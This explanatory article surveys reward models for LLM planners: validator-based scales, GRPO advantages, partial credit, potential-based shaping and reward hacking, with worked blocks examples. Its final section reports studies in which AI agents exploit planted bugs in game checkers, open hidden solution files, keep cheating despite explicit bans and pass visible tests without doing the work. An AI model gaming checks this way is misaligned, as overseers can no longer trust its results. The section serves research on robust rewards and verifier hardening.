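# Reward models as feedback for LLM planning: rule-based, data-derived and learned designs, and how they fail

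## What is a planning reward model, and what are its three kinds?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that finds a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Traditional planners are search programs that need the problem written in a formal language. Large language models can instead write a plan directly from a description in words, for tasks such as stacking blocks, booking a trip or working through a website, but the plan may not work. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues, 2025) reports some promise on short tasks and frequent failure on long ones, and adds that even a plan that works can be far less efficient than necessary.

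A planning reward model is a function that takes a problem and either a plan or a single step of a plan, and returns a numerical score, which can be used as feedback to get better plans. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, defines the term about as broadly, covering both hand-written checks and trained networks, but then mostly uses it for trained networks, as many papers do. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) uses the term for both, describing a "rule-based" and a "model-based" reward model. The broad definition suits planning better because a plan checker and a neural judge can serve the same function in a training loop.

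### Planning problems and valid plans

Aghzal and colleagues define a planning problem as a tuple (S, A, T, s_init, G). *Large Language Models for Planning* (Cao, Men and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition with slightly different symbols. S is the set of possible states of the environment, and A is the set of actions. The transition function T maps a state and an action to the next state. The problem starts in state s_init, and G is the set of goal states. A plan is a sequence of actions (a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁). Each action aᵢ takes the environment from state sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁ = T(sᵢ, aᵢ), and the plan solves the problem if the last state, sₙ, is in G.

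The standard formal language for such problems is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL action has preconditions, which must be true before the action can happen, and effects, which are true afterwards. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino et al., 2026) defines a plan as valid if and only if each action's preconditions are true when the action is due and the plan reaches the goal state. A program called a validator, most often VAL, can check both conditions exactly.

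A small problem known as the Sussman anomaly, after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman, shows what is at stake in scoring. There are three blocks, a table and one robot hand. Block C stands on A, and B is on the table by itself. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) gives the PDDL for a version with four actions: pick up a block from the table, put a held block down on the table, stack a held block on another block, and unstack a block from the one beneath it. The hand must be empty before it grasps anything, and it can only grasp a block with nothing on top. The shortest plan has six actions:

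1. unstack C from A
2. put down C
3. pick up B
4. stack B on C
5. pick up A
6. stack A on B

No shorter plan works, because A and B both have to move, and C has to come off A before A can leave the table. All three blocks therefore move at least once. In this version each move takes two actions, one to grasp and one to release, as *Photo-Realistic Blocksworld Dataset* (2018) explains.

Pursuing either half of the goal on its own first leads to extra work. Picking up B and stacking it on C achieves one half in two actions, but A is now under two blocks, and the planner needs eight more actions, compared with six at the start. Moving C to the table and then A onto B achieves the other half, but leaves B stuck under A. Either route can still end in a valid plan of ten actions. This matters for scoring plans, because a plan can achieve half the goal while moving further from the whole goal, and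 a valid plan can still be wasteful.

Blocks are also an easy case because the planner sees the whole state and every action has exactly one result. Aghzal and colleagues class web navigation and travel planning as partially observable, meaning the agent sees only part of the state. Some environments also involve chance. In certain games in TextWorld, a benchmark of text adventures, the action "go down" moves the agent down only 75% of the time. An agent in such a setting usually chooses each action after seeing what the last one did. The reward model then has to score the agent's trajectory, which is the full record of its messages, its actions and the environment's responses. Often no program can check that record as VAL checks a list of block moves.

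### Where the score goes

Developers can use a score to train the language model that writes the plans, or to help choose among its plans without changing the model. In training, the language model is called the policy, the usual reinforcement learning term for whatever picks the actions, and each complete attempt sampled from it is called a rollout.

The training method that recurs most often in this field is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes several rollouts for the same problem, and the reward model scores each one. GRPO then converts every score rᵢ into an advantage, which measures how good that rollout was by the standard of its own group:

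Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Every token of a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how much one update can gain from shifting a token's probability, and a penalty term discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference copy of itself. Older methods such as PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) train a second network to estimate the expected score, whereas this method uses the group average as the estimate.

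Belcamino and colleagues used GRPO with groups of three plans and four possible rewards: 1.0 for a valid plan, 0.1 for one that is well formed but misses the goal, −0.1 for one that breaks a precondition, and 0 for syntax errors and other failures. Suppose the policy writes these three plans for the Sussman problem:

| Rollout | Result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six-action plan | Valid | 1.0 | +1.39 |
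| Pick up B, stack B on C, stop | Runs, misses the goal | 0.1 | −0.49 |
| Pick up A, stack A on B | Fails at once, since C is on A | −0.1 | −0.91 |

The mean reward is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.48, dividing by the number of rollouts as in the *Dr. MAS* (2026) formula for agent trajectories. The half-finished plan earned a positive reward, but training pushes the policy away from it because the valid plan raises the group's mean above that reward. If the valid plan is replaced with another that breaks a precondition, the rewards become 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, and the half-finished plan's advantage rises to +1.41, slightly higher than the correct plan's advantage in the first group. GRPO judges each plan only relative to the others in its group, so if all three earn the same reward, the policy learns nothing from them. This is a practical concern early in training. Belcamino and colleagues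 found rewards extremely sparse when they started from the raw pretrained model, so they first trained it for one epoch on worked examples.

A cruder use of scores is to build preference pairs. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of outputs, and the scores are used only to determine which output in each pair is better. The group in the table yields three such pairs. The pairs don't record whether a plan scored higher by 0.2 or by 0.9, so the reward model only needs to rank plans correctly.

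Best-of-N involves no training. The policy samples N plans, the reward model scores them, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. This is easy to set up and works with any policy, but it can only return a plan that the policy could already write. Tree search also scores plans before they are finished. In Monte Carlo tree search, which *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (2026) summarises, the program repeatedly selects a promising partial sequence, extends it, simulates how it might continue, and passes the resulting reward back up the tree to guide the next selection. The Sussman problem arises when unfinished plans are scored, because a search that counts achieved parts of the goal will give a higher score to the branch where B goes straight onto C.

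### Rules, data and trained models

Cao and colleagues, whose survey covers more than 300 papers on planning with language models, write that a reward model can be "rule-based, model-learned, or learned from data". They do not define the three kinds, and they go on to sort systems by whether they score the result or the steps. Taken literally, "model-learned" and "learned from data" overlap, because a trained reward model learns from data. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes model-based reward design as training a reward model "from data".

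Other papers classify reward models differently. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, distinguish learned models, rule-based functions and language models prompted to act as judges. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same three categories, while Wu uses two, "model-based" and "model-free". None of these schemes has a separate category for scores calculated from example plans or trial runs, although planning research produces plenty of both.

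One can tell the three kinds of reward model apart by asking what somebody would have to change for the same plan to get a different score.

A rule-based reward scores a plan with an explicit program or formula. For example, VAL scores the six-action plan by executing it against the PDDL description, and the score changes only if someone rewrites the description or the scoring scale.

A data-derived reward is computed from reference plans, demonstrations or the results of trial runs. One could store the six-action plan and measure what share of its actions a new plan reproduces. One could also let the policy finish the plan twenty times from the position after "pick up B" and use the fraction of successes as the value of that first step. These calculations are as explicit as any rule, but the score depends on which plan is stored or which policy runs the trials.

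A learned reward is a score that a trained neural network produces from the problem and the plan, such as 0.83. The score can't be traced to a line of code, and changing it means retraining the network, replacing it or, if the judge is a prompted language model, rewording the prompt. Yang and colleagues distinguish prompted judges from reward models trained for the purpose. For a planner, the main similarity is that both scores depend on how a neural network interprets the text.

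The line between rule-based and data-derived rewards is not perfectly sharp. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the accuracy reward for mathematics checks a model's final answer by rule and is generally called rule-based, although the answer key is a kind of data. The label does little harm when a question has one right answer, but a planning problem may have many valid plans, and a stored plan is only one example. Yang and colleagues also classify as rule-based a reward that compares the structure of generated code with that of a reference solution. Under the definition used here, that reward is data-derived, because a correct program built differently would lose marks for not resembling the reference.

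Real systems combine the kinds, in sequence or side by side. *DeepSeekMath* gave its policy a learned reward, from a model trained on data that a rule had labelled by checking whether answers were correct. Yang and colleagues describe longer chains for scoring individual steps. A program samples many continuations from a step, a rule checks which ones end correctly, and a network trained on the counts gives the final score. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) combines the kinds side by side in its planning agent's search tasks. An answer that exactly matches the known one earns 1, and a language model scores any other answer 0 or 1. In such cases it seems best to name the kind after whatever produces the reward the policy receives, and to remember that this reward carries any errors from earlier stages.

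### Outcome and process rewards

Rewards can also be divided by what they score, independently of the first division. An outcome reward is one score for the finished plan or trajectory, while a process reward is a separate score for each step. In the notation of *Graph Reasoning Paradigm*, an outcome reward is R = r(s_T), a function of the final state alone, and process rewards are summed over the steps, R = Σ r(s_t, a_t).

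The half-finished blocks plan shows why scoring individual steps is attractive. An outcome reward shows only that the plan missed the goal, not why. A process reward could identify "pick up B" as the mistake, but only if it accounts for what comes later. A process reward that only checked preconditions would pass both actions, because both are legal.

Each of the three kinds can score either outcomes or single steps. Among rule-based rewards, the VAL reward of Belcamino and colleagues scores outcomes, while *Internalizing the Future* scores single steps with a penalty of 0.01 for invalid actions. The other four examples come from the survey by Cao and colleagues. Two are data-derived. Wei and colleagues trained a software-engineering model on the textual similarity between its code patches and reference patches, and Jiao and colleagues ranked trajectories by synthetic process rewards and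 used the ranking for DPO. The other two use learned models. WebRL, a training method for web agents, has a language model decide whether the agent completed its task, and Q*, a search method for multi-step reasoning, uses a process reward model to rate each step.

| What fixes the score | Outcome reward | Process reward |
|---|---|---|
| A written rule | VAL reward (Belcamino and colleagues) | Invalid-action penalty (*Internalizing the Future*) |
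| A computation over data | Patch similarity (Wei and colleagues) | Synthetic step rewards (Jiao and colleagues) |
| A trained model's judgement | WebRL | Q* |

The entry for Jiao and colleagues is the least certain, because step scores computed from trial runs are often then used as labels to train a network.

Researchers disagree about whether process rewards are worth the trouble. Cao and colleagues credit them with more detailed guidance but object to their complex design, the computation they require and the expensive data. The evidence from DeepSeek is mixed. In *DeepSeekMath*, a model with 1.3 billion parameters did better on two mathematics benchmarks with step scores than with outcome scores alone. A year later, in *DeepSeek-R1*, the company's researchers used neither outcome nor process reward networks for reasoning tasks, because they had seen policies exploit such networks in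 large-scale training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an exact check of the final answer gives enough signal in mathematics and code, even over long chains of reasoning. This argument also applies to planning in PDDL, which has such a check, but mostly not to booking a holiday, where the value of step scores still has to be shown. Yang and colleagues object to dense rewards more generally, because every extra component in a score gives the policy one more thing to exploit.

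### Environment feedback and self-critique

Cao and colleagues treat reward models as one of three sources of feedback for training planners. The second is the environment, which supplies signs of success or failure, changes of state, "or rewards". The third covers feedback a model generates about its own work and some feedback from other models.

Reward-model feedback is distinct in principle from observations and self-critique. If a planner tries to pick up block A while block C is on top of it, the simulator returns an error, which is an observation. The error becomes reward-model feedback when a function converts it into a number, such as −0.1. Pure self-critique uses only text, with no numerical score. The policy rereads its plan, detects that A is covered, and writes a better plan.

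The categories in the survey by Cao and colleagues overlap. They place code interpreters that verify a program under environmental feedback, but they discuss ReTool, which trains a model on the results of running code, under reward models. They place AutoMathCritique under self-generated and external feedback, although it trains separate critique models to supervise reasoning step by step, which is very close to what a process reward model does. SPPO is in the same category, although it relies on a preference model. Wu uses a different division and counts compilers, interactive systems and a model's ratings of its own outputs all as sources of reward. The working definition settles most of these cases. If the policy receives a number, there is a reward model, and its kind depends on how the number is determined. A policy that grades its own plans for training is therefore using a learned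 reward, with the same network as judge and planner.

### When the score and the plan part company

People want plans that work, use reasonable resources and avoid side effects. A reward model measures a proxy for these goals, and each kind of reward model fails in a different way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a rule is only as reliable as its correctness and coverage. For example, a rule that checks only validity gives the ten-action detour full marks. Scoring against a reference plan penalises good plans that look different from it, and a trained judge can be wrong. Even small errors can matter because training and search both seek high scores, including scores that result from those errors. Reward hacking means raising the score in a way that does not serve the purpose the score stands for.

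*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A true reward and its proxy are a hackable pair if there are two policies, π and π′, such that π′ collects more proxy reward on average than π but less true reward. The paper's example is a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom, the pair is not hackable, because no choice of rooms that earns more proxy reward leaves the house worse off. The pair becomes hackable if the proxy rewards only the attic, since a robot that cleans just the attic then outscores one that cleans both other rooms.

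The blocks problem gives a planning example. The proxy is the fraction of the goal's two parts that hold at the end, and the true reward is 1 if the problem is solved and 0 otherwise. One policy solves the problem four times in ten and otherwise writes plans that fail at the first action, so it averages 0.4 on both measures. Another policy always puts B on C and stops. It averages 0.5 on the proxy but 0 on the true reward, because it never solves the problem.

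Skalse and colleagues proved that hackability is very hard to avoid. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative, because a bad pair of policies may exist without training moving from the better to the worse. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore defines reward hacking relative to the base policy, which is the policy before optimisation. It calls a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the states and actions the base policy visits. Reward hacking has occurred if optimising that proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. This definition covers both hand-written and learned rewards. It is also less strict, since a planner that exploits flaws in its score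 but still solves more problems than before does not count as hacking.

Their version shows how testing a reward model in advance can miss a flaw. In the blocks example, suppose the base policy is the one that succeeds four times in ten. The proxy and the true reward agree exactly on every plan it writes, so a check on those plans would find a perfect correlation. The two rewards disagree on a plan that the base policy never writes but that a planner could reach later in training.

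## How does a rule-based reward score a plan, and where can the rule fail?

VAL, which Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox described in 2004, simulates a plan symbolically, one action at a time. Belcamino and colleagues note that work on planning with language models mostly uses VAL to filter finished plans, prompt repairs or clean datasets, and rarely uses it to train the model. Three papers from 2026, including theirs, turn the verdicts of VAL or a similar verifier into a training reward, each on a different scale.

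### What the validator checks

A plan goes through up to four checks:

1. The validator reads the plan. Every line must name an action that the domain defines and apply it to existing objects of the right type.
2. It executes the plan. It compares the preconditions of the first action with the starting state, applies the action's effects to get the next state, and continues in the same way. The run ends at any action whose preconditions do not hold.
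3. If the problem sets constraints on the route, the validator checks them against the sequence of states.
4. It compares the final state with the goal.

*SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a method for training small robot planners, applies the checks in this order and labels each plan by the first check it fails. Every plan therefore gets exactly one of five labels: format error, precondition violation, safety violation, goal failure or success. Of the two failed Sussman plans in the previous section, "pick up A, stack A on B" is a precondition violation and "pick up B, stack B on C" is a goal failure.

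PDDL3, a later version of the language, adds constraints on how a plan reaches its goal. In Spanner, one of the test domains in *SLoSa*, a worker collects spanners and tightens nuts, and a constraint can require nut 1 to be tight before nut 2. A plan that tightens them in the opposite order fails even though it reaches the goal. *SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar constraints to forbid placing anything on a fragile block or using a faulty gripper. Both papers call these safety constraints.

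The reading check doesn't measure planning, but it can determine most of the results. Before training, 98.5% of the outputs from the smallest model in *SLoSa* were format errors. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) used a more lenient parser to study the plans themselves, accepting "truck0" where the PDDL file has "t0". The three training papers deal with the problem by training their models on worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) before applying the reward.

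### Three scales

Belcamino and colleagues use the four fixed values from the previous section, so every legal plan that misses the goal gets a reward of 0.1, no matter how close it comes.

Fan and colleagues give each type of failure an interval, and a progress term ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the position within it:

r = r⁻ + (r⁺ − r⁻) × ρ

Here r⁻ and r⁺ are the ends of the interval. If a plan misses the goal, ρ is the fraction of goal conditions that hold at the end. If a plan breaks a precondition or a safety constraint, ρ is the step number where this happens divided by the length of a stored reference solution. The intervals are −0.9 to −0.6 for safety violations, −0.6 to −0.3 for precondition violations and −0.4 to −0.1 for missed goals. Unreadable output gets −1 and a valid plan gets 1.

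Xu and colleagues also use intervals, but they measure progress by distance. A classical planner computes d_init, the length of the shortest plan from the starting state to the goal, and d_res, the length of the shortest plan from the state that the candidate plan reached. Progress is then

φ = (d_init − d_res) / (d_init + d_res + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The value approaches 1 near the goal, is 0 for a plan that got no closer, and is negative for a plan that moved away. The reward is

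r = ℓ + (h − ℓ) × (φ + 1) / 2

where ℓ and h are the ends of the interval: −0.9 and −0.7 for precondition violations, −0.6 and −0.4 for safety violations, −0.3 and −0.1 for missed goals. If an action's preconditions fail, the planner measures the distance from the state just before that action.

The Sussman problem shows how far the scales differ. The table assumes that the stored reference is the six-action plan.

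| Plan | Belcamino and colleagues | SafeGen-LLM | SLoSa |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six actions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unstack C, put down C, stop | 0.10 | −0.40 | −0.18 |
| Unstack C, put down C, pick up A, stack A on B, stop | 0.10 | −0.25 | −0.20 |
| Pick up B, stack B on C, stop | 0.10 | −0.25 | −0.21 |
| Pick up A (impossible, since C is on it) | −0.10 | −0.55 | −0.80 |
| Unreadable text | 0.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

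A plan that stops once C is on the table achieves neither part of the goal, but only four actions remain. A longer plan that then stacks A on B achieves one part, but B can't be moved while A is on it, so six actions remain, as many as at the start. Counting goals gives the longer plan the higher score, −0.25 against −0.40. The distance formula gives the shorter plan the higher score. Its d_res is 4, so φ is 2/10 and the reward is −0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = −0.18. The longer plan's d_res is 6, so φ is 0 and the reward is −0.20.

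Distance is the better guide here, but measuring it requires a planner that can solve the remaining problem. If the planner runs out of time, the plan gets the lowest progress value, even if it was close to the goal. *SLoSa* also describes the remaining problem as keeping the actions and the goal but does not mention the safety constraints, so the shortest route measured may violate them.

### Which failure is worse?

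The two interval scales differ on whether a safety violation is worse than a failed precondition. Fan and colleagues rank safety violations lower, reasoning that a safety constraint is an explicit requirement of the whole domain, while a failed precondition is a local misuse of an action and need not lead to an unsafe state. Xu and colleagues rank failed preconditions lower because a plan that cannot run to its end produces no complete sequence of states. Among plans that do run, they treat a safety violation as worse than a missed goal. Several researchers, including Fan and Xu, worked on both papers, but *SLoSa* does not compare the two rankings.

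The better order probably depends on what happens to the plan next. If it goes straight to a robot, the earlier ranking seems wiser, because a controller may reject an impossible action but will carry out an unsafe one. If a verifier screens every plan first, neither impossible nor unsafe plans reach the robot, so it makes more sense to reward plans that at least run.

One result in *SafeGen-LLM* fits its ranking. After *SafeGen-LLM* trained Llama-8B with this reward, the model's safety violations in Ferry, a domain about transporting cars, fell from 16% to 4%, while its precondition violations rose from 4% to 8%. However, these are changes of only six and two plans out of 50. In *SLoSa*, safety violations made up at most 1% of outputs even before reinforcement learning, so its choice of order can't have had much effect.

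The labelling in *SafeGen-LLM* also weakens its ranking of faults. A plan counts as a safety violation only if VAL's output includes no failed precondition, so a plan whose output includes both faults gets the milder penalty for a failed precondition.

### What training with these rewards achieved

Belcamino and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters on ten domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. After one epoch (one pass through the examples) of supervised training, 51.9% of its plans were valid. Half an epoch of GRPO with the VAL reward raised this to 80.1%. The second half-epoch brought no gain, and the final model scored 78.1% on the test set.

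Imitation without any reward did slightly better, with the same base model reaching 82.9% after three epochs of copying reference plans. But the reinforcement learning run used a compact plan notation that made imitation harder, and three epochs of copying alone in that notation reached only 72.2%. The gap between this model and the one trained with the reward was largest in Blocksworld, where they solved 4% and 92% of problems, respectively.

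The reverse happened in Parking, where the model trained with the reward scored 14% and the other model scored 62%. Belcamino and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward can hurt performance in some domains. That may be right, but the model trained with the reward had only one epoch of supervised training, while the other had three. A model trained for one epoch in the standard notation scored 10% on Parking, so too little supervised training could explain the low score just as well.

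*SafeGen-LLM* and *SLoSa* both use the Blocksworld, Ferry, Spanner and Grippers domains. In Grippers, a robot carries objects between rooms. The SafeGen-LLM figures for Llama-8B and Qwen3-14B in the table below are averages over all four domains.

| Training experiment | Valid plans before GRPO | Valid plans after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Belcamino and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | 51.9% | 80.1% |
| SafeGen-LLM, Mistral-7B (Blocksworld only) | 66% | 82% |
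| SafeGen-LLM, Llama-8B | 72% | 85.5% |
| SafeGen-LLM, Qwen3-14B | 87% | 95.5% |
| SLoSa, Qwen3-4B | 59% | 70.5% |
| SLoSa, Llama-8B | 62% | 74% |
| SLoSa, Qwen3-14B | 67% | 76% |

The gains are consistent across models, but the three papers use different test problems, so their results cannot be used to rank the scales. Neither of the two papers with intervals trains the same model on a plain pass-or-fail reward for comparison, so it remains unclear how much the intervals and progress terms contribute. In *SLoSa*, most of the improvement came from fewer failed preconditions. For Qwen3-4B, these fell from 36.5% of outputs to 25%, while missed goals stayed at 1.5%.

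Xu and colleagues also report that two much larger models without special training did worse on the same problems. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 26.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 31%. These scores are weak evidence about the limits of large models, because every model in the test had to write its plan without any intermediate reasoning. In a separate test by Fan and colleagues, the older GPT-5.2 took about 100 seconds per problem and solved all 48 Blocksworld and all 48 Grippers problems, including many that classical planners could not solve within five minutes.

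An exact reward did not produce a general planner either. Belcamino and colleagues tested their models on 250 problems from each of two domains absent from training, Rover and Briefcase, and none of the plans were valid. The plans were well formed and seldom broke a precondition, but they looped or wandered. The reward of 0.1 for legal plans that miss the goal cannot explain this, because models trained only on examples behaved the same way. The cause may be the small model or the narrow range of domains. *SafeGen-LLM* does not test whether planning transfers to unseen domains, because its "cross-domain" test uses new problems from the four domains on which the model trained.

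### Groups with nothing to compare

Groups of equal scores, from which GRPO learns nothing, are common with a pass-or-fail reward. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a group of K attempts ties with probability

pᴷ + (1 − p)ᴷ

For groups of four, this is about 81% when the planner solves one problem in twenty, and still 25% when it solves 70%.

Supervised training beforehand raises p. A curriculum that starts with easy problems has a similar effect, and both interval papers use one. In *SLoSa*, early training draws easy, medium and hard problems in the ratio 6:3:1, and late training in the ratio 1:3:6. Partial credit also helps, by scoring some failures higher than others. Xu and colleagues also leave any remaining tied groups out of the update, because the penalty for drifting from the reference model would still act on them, with no reward signal to offset it.

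Partial credit cannot distinguish between plans that fail at the same point. Armony and colleagues found that 58.3% of the invalid plans in their tests broke a rule at the first action. These plans never leave the starting state, so the SLoSa formula would give all of them −0.80 in the Sussman problem. The models they tested had no special training in planning, and the percentage may well be lower after supervised fine-tuning.

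Partial credit also creates small score differences, which standard GRPO makes count as much as large ones because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one of four plans stops after putting C down, for −0.18, and the other three go on to stack A on B, for −0.20 each. The first plan gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, the same values as if it had scored 1 and the rest 0. The formula in *SafeGen-LLM* subtracts the group mean without dividing, so the same scores would give the first plan only +0.015. With the standard formula, a scale that ranks two failures in the wrong order can mislead training as much when their scores are close as when they are far apart.

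### A scale in the wrong order

The scale in the paper by Belcamino and colleagues has such a misranking. Unreadable text scores 0, more than a readable plan with a failed precondition, which scores −0.1. Consider a group of three with one piece of gibberish and two plans that break a precondition:

| Rollout | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable text | 0 | +1.41 |
| Failed precondition | −0.1 | −0.71 |
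| Failed precondition | −0.1 | −0.71 |

Training on this group makes the gibberish more likely. The push is slightly stronger than the +1.39 the correct plan received in the previous section's example.

The paper reports no such exploit. The starting model probably prevented it, since more than half of its plans were already valid, and gibberish gets a negative advantage in any group of three that also contains a valid plan. A weaker starting model would have had less protection. The remedy is to give unreadable output the lowest score, as both later papers do.

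*SafeGen-LLM* has a smaller ordering fault. Fan and colleagues state that a worse type of failure always scores lower than a milder one, but their published intervals overlap. Precondition violations can score as high as −0.3 and missed goals as low as −0.4, so a plan that breaks a precondition late can score higher than a legal plan that achieves no part of the goal. Moving one boundary would fix this. The intervals in *SLoSa* leave a gap between each type of failure and the next.

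### Progress divided by the plan's own length

If a progress term divided the step at which a plan first fails by the plan's own length, the policy could raise its reward by writing shorter plans. A seven-action plan for the Sussman problem that makes its first mistake at step six would score 6/7. A plan consisting only of "pick up A" fails at step one of one, so it would score 1, the maximum.

To avoid this, Fan and colleagues divide by the length of the reference solution instead. With a six-action reference, the long plan scores 6/6 and the short one 1/6. The rule now uses the length of a stored plan, which makes it slightly data-derived, although the new plan does not have to resemble the stored one.

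The rule with a fixed denominator can also reward useless steps, because the numerator counts every step before the failure. A policy could pick up B and put it down twice, then attempt the impossible "pick up A". The failure now comes at step five, so ρ is 5/6 and the reward rises from −0.55 to −0.35. A legal plan that clears C off A and stops is much closer to a solution but earns only −0.40. Fan and colleagues do not report any padding of this kind. Under the SLoSa formula, the reward stays at −0.80 because the state before the failure is the starting state with or without the padding.

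### Paying for circles

Padding is a mild form of an old problem in reinforcement learning. When Randløv and Alstrøm taught an agent to ride a simulated bicycle in 1998, they added rewards for progress towards the goal, known as "shaping" rewards. The agent learned to ride in a loop and collect them repeatedly.

A planner that gets a reward at every step can do the same with blocks. Suppose it earns 1 point whenever a part of the goal becomes true, plus 1 point for solving the whole problem. The six-action plan earns 3 points. The planner can instead put B on C, lift it off and repeat. After ten actions, it has placed B on C five times and earned 5 points without solving the problem.

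Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known bugs of this sort to the form of the added reward and showed which form avoids them. One chooses a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward for each move from state s to state s′. The discount factor γ, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. Potential-based shaping charges the planner for losing ground as well as paying it for gaining ground. Over a plan of n actions, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, and the discounted total is

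γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

With γ = 1, any path that returns to its starting state adds zero reward in total. In the blocks example, let Φ be the number of goal parts that hold. The planner gains a point each time B goes onto C and loses one each time B comes off, so the ten-action loop earns 1 point in total, while the six-action plan still earns 3.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) proves that adding a difference of potentials leaves the optimal policy unchanged for any function Φ, not just the one in this example. It also proves that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may make a suboptimal policy score highest.

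A language model can stop its plan anywhere, and then the final potential does not cancel. This is harmless if Φ is highest at the goal, but an arbitrary Φ could reward the planner for stopping elsewhere. The theorem also guarantees only that the best policy stays the same, not that failures are ranked sensibly. With the number of goal parts as the potential, stopping with A on B earns 1 point and stopping with C on the table earns 0. If Φ is instead minus the number of actions remaining, the two plans earn 0 and 2. Both potentials rank the valid plan highest, but in a GRPO group with no valid plan, they would teach the model opposite preferences between these failures. Ng and colleagues describe how to build potentials from distances and from subgoals, and distances suit the Sussman problem better.

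### Hazards outside the specification

Even a perfectly designed scale is limited by the description it relies on. VAL can verify that a plan works in the world the PDDL file describes, but the real world may differ.

Xu and colleagues tested this with a desktop robot arm that stacks blocks. A vision-language model takes the safety requirements and images of the starting and desired arrangements, and writes the PDDL problem. A small trained planner then writes a plan, and the arm executes it only if the verifier accepts it. In 30 trials with the planner trained only on examples, the verifier accepted 17 plans and the arm completed 13. In 30 trials with the planner also trained with GRPO, the verifier accepted 19 plans and the arm completed 14. Across both sets of trials, 9 of the 36 accepted plans failed during execution.

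The failures happened either because the arm placed a block too imprecisely or because the stack grew beyond the arm's reach. Engineers could handle the reach problem by adding a height limit to the constraints. Imprecision is harder to handle, because an action in ordinary PDDL always has its stated effect. Also, if the vision-language model misreads an image, even a correct verifier will check the plan against the wrong problem.

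Writing a hazard into the specification can lead to safer plans. Fan and colleagues ran two plans for the same blocks problem on a similar arm. The plan that violated a constraint on the order of two stacking moves caused a collision, while the plan that satisfied it finished safely. This was a single demonstration, and the researchers already knew about the hazard.

A model also learns nothing from a constraint that no plan in the training data would have broken. Xu and colleagues therefore keep a training problem only if its constraint rules out the plan that a classical planner found without the constraint, and another valid plan remains. They tested this choice at the supervised stage, with training sets of equal size. A model trained on unconstrained plans broke a constraint in 80% of the plans that reached the goal. The figure fell to 5.4% when half of the training problems had constraints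 that changed the solution, and to 0.8% when all of them did. Likewise, a constraint that no sampled plan breaks never changes a reward score.

### Agents that exploit the checker

In the three training experiments, the policy outputs a list of actions and has no access to the verifier. Agents with tools, however, often work in the same computer environment as the verifier, where they may find a bug in it or a file containing the answer.

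In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) deliberately planted such flaws to see which agents would use them. They took TextArena, a collection of text games, and gave each agent a mock file system containing the game's source code and other files. Because the researchers placed the flaws themselves, a program can detect when an agent uses one, without a human or a language model judging the behaviour.

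Two of the games are classic planning problems. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between pegs and may not put a larger disk on a smaller one. The planted bug loosens that check, which makes much shorter solutions possible. In the 15-Puzzle, the player may only slide a tile into the empty space, but the faulty program accepts a swap of any two neighbouring tiles. In PDDL terms, both bugs remove a precondition. VAL would accept the same illegal plans if the domain file omitted that precondition.

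Twelve models played the five games with planted bugs, in runs of three games each. On average, they exploited a bug in 34.8% of runs, from 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 50% for Qwen3.6-plus. They opened a planted solution file less often, in 12.7% of runs. How often a model exploited bugs poorly predicted how often it opened the solution file. GPT-5.4, for example, never opened the file but exploited a bug in 28% of runs.

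In further experiments with five models, most cheated more as the games became harder, for example with more disks. An explicit ban on hacking reduced it but did not eliminate it. Some of the hacks may have been accidents, since a weak player can put a large disk on a small one by mistake. Roth and colleagues argue that many were deliberate, because some models acknowledged the rules in their reasoning before breaking them and models that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

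Accidental flaws are common too. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit of 1,860 command-line tasks for agents. Three leading models were told to pass each task's checker without doing the task, and they could not see the checker's code. They succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. Because the models were trying to cheat, this figure measures how many checkers can be exploited, not how often agents exploit them. Such an audit also lets developers repair a checker before they train on it.

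Agents sometimes cheat without encouragement. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before they could see anyone else's work, 33% cheated.

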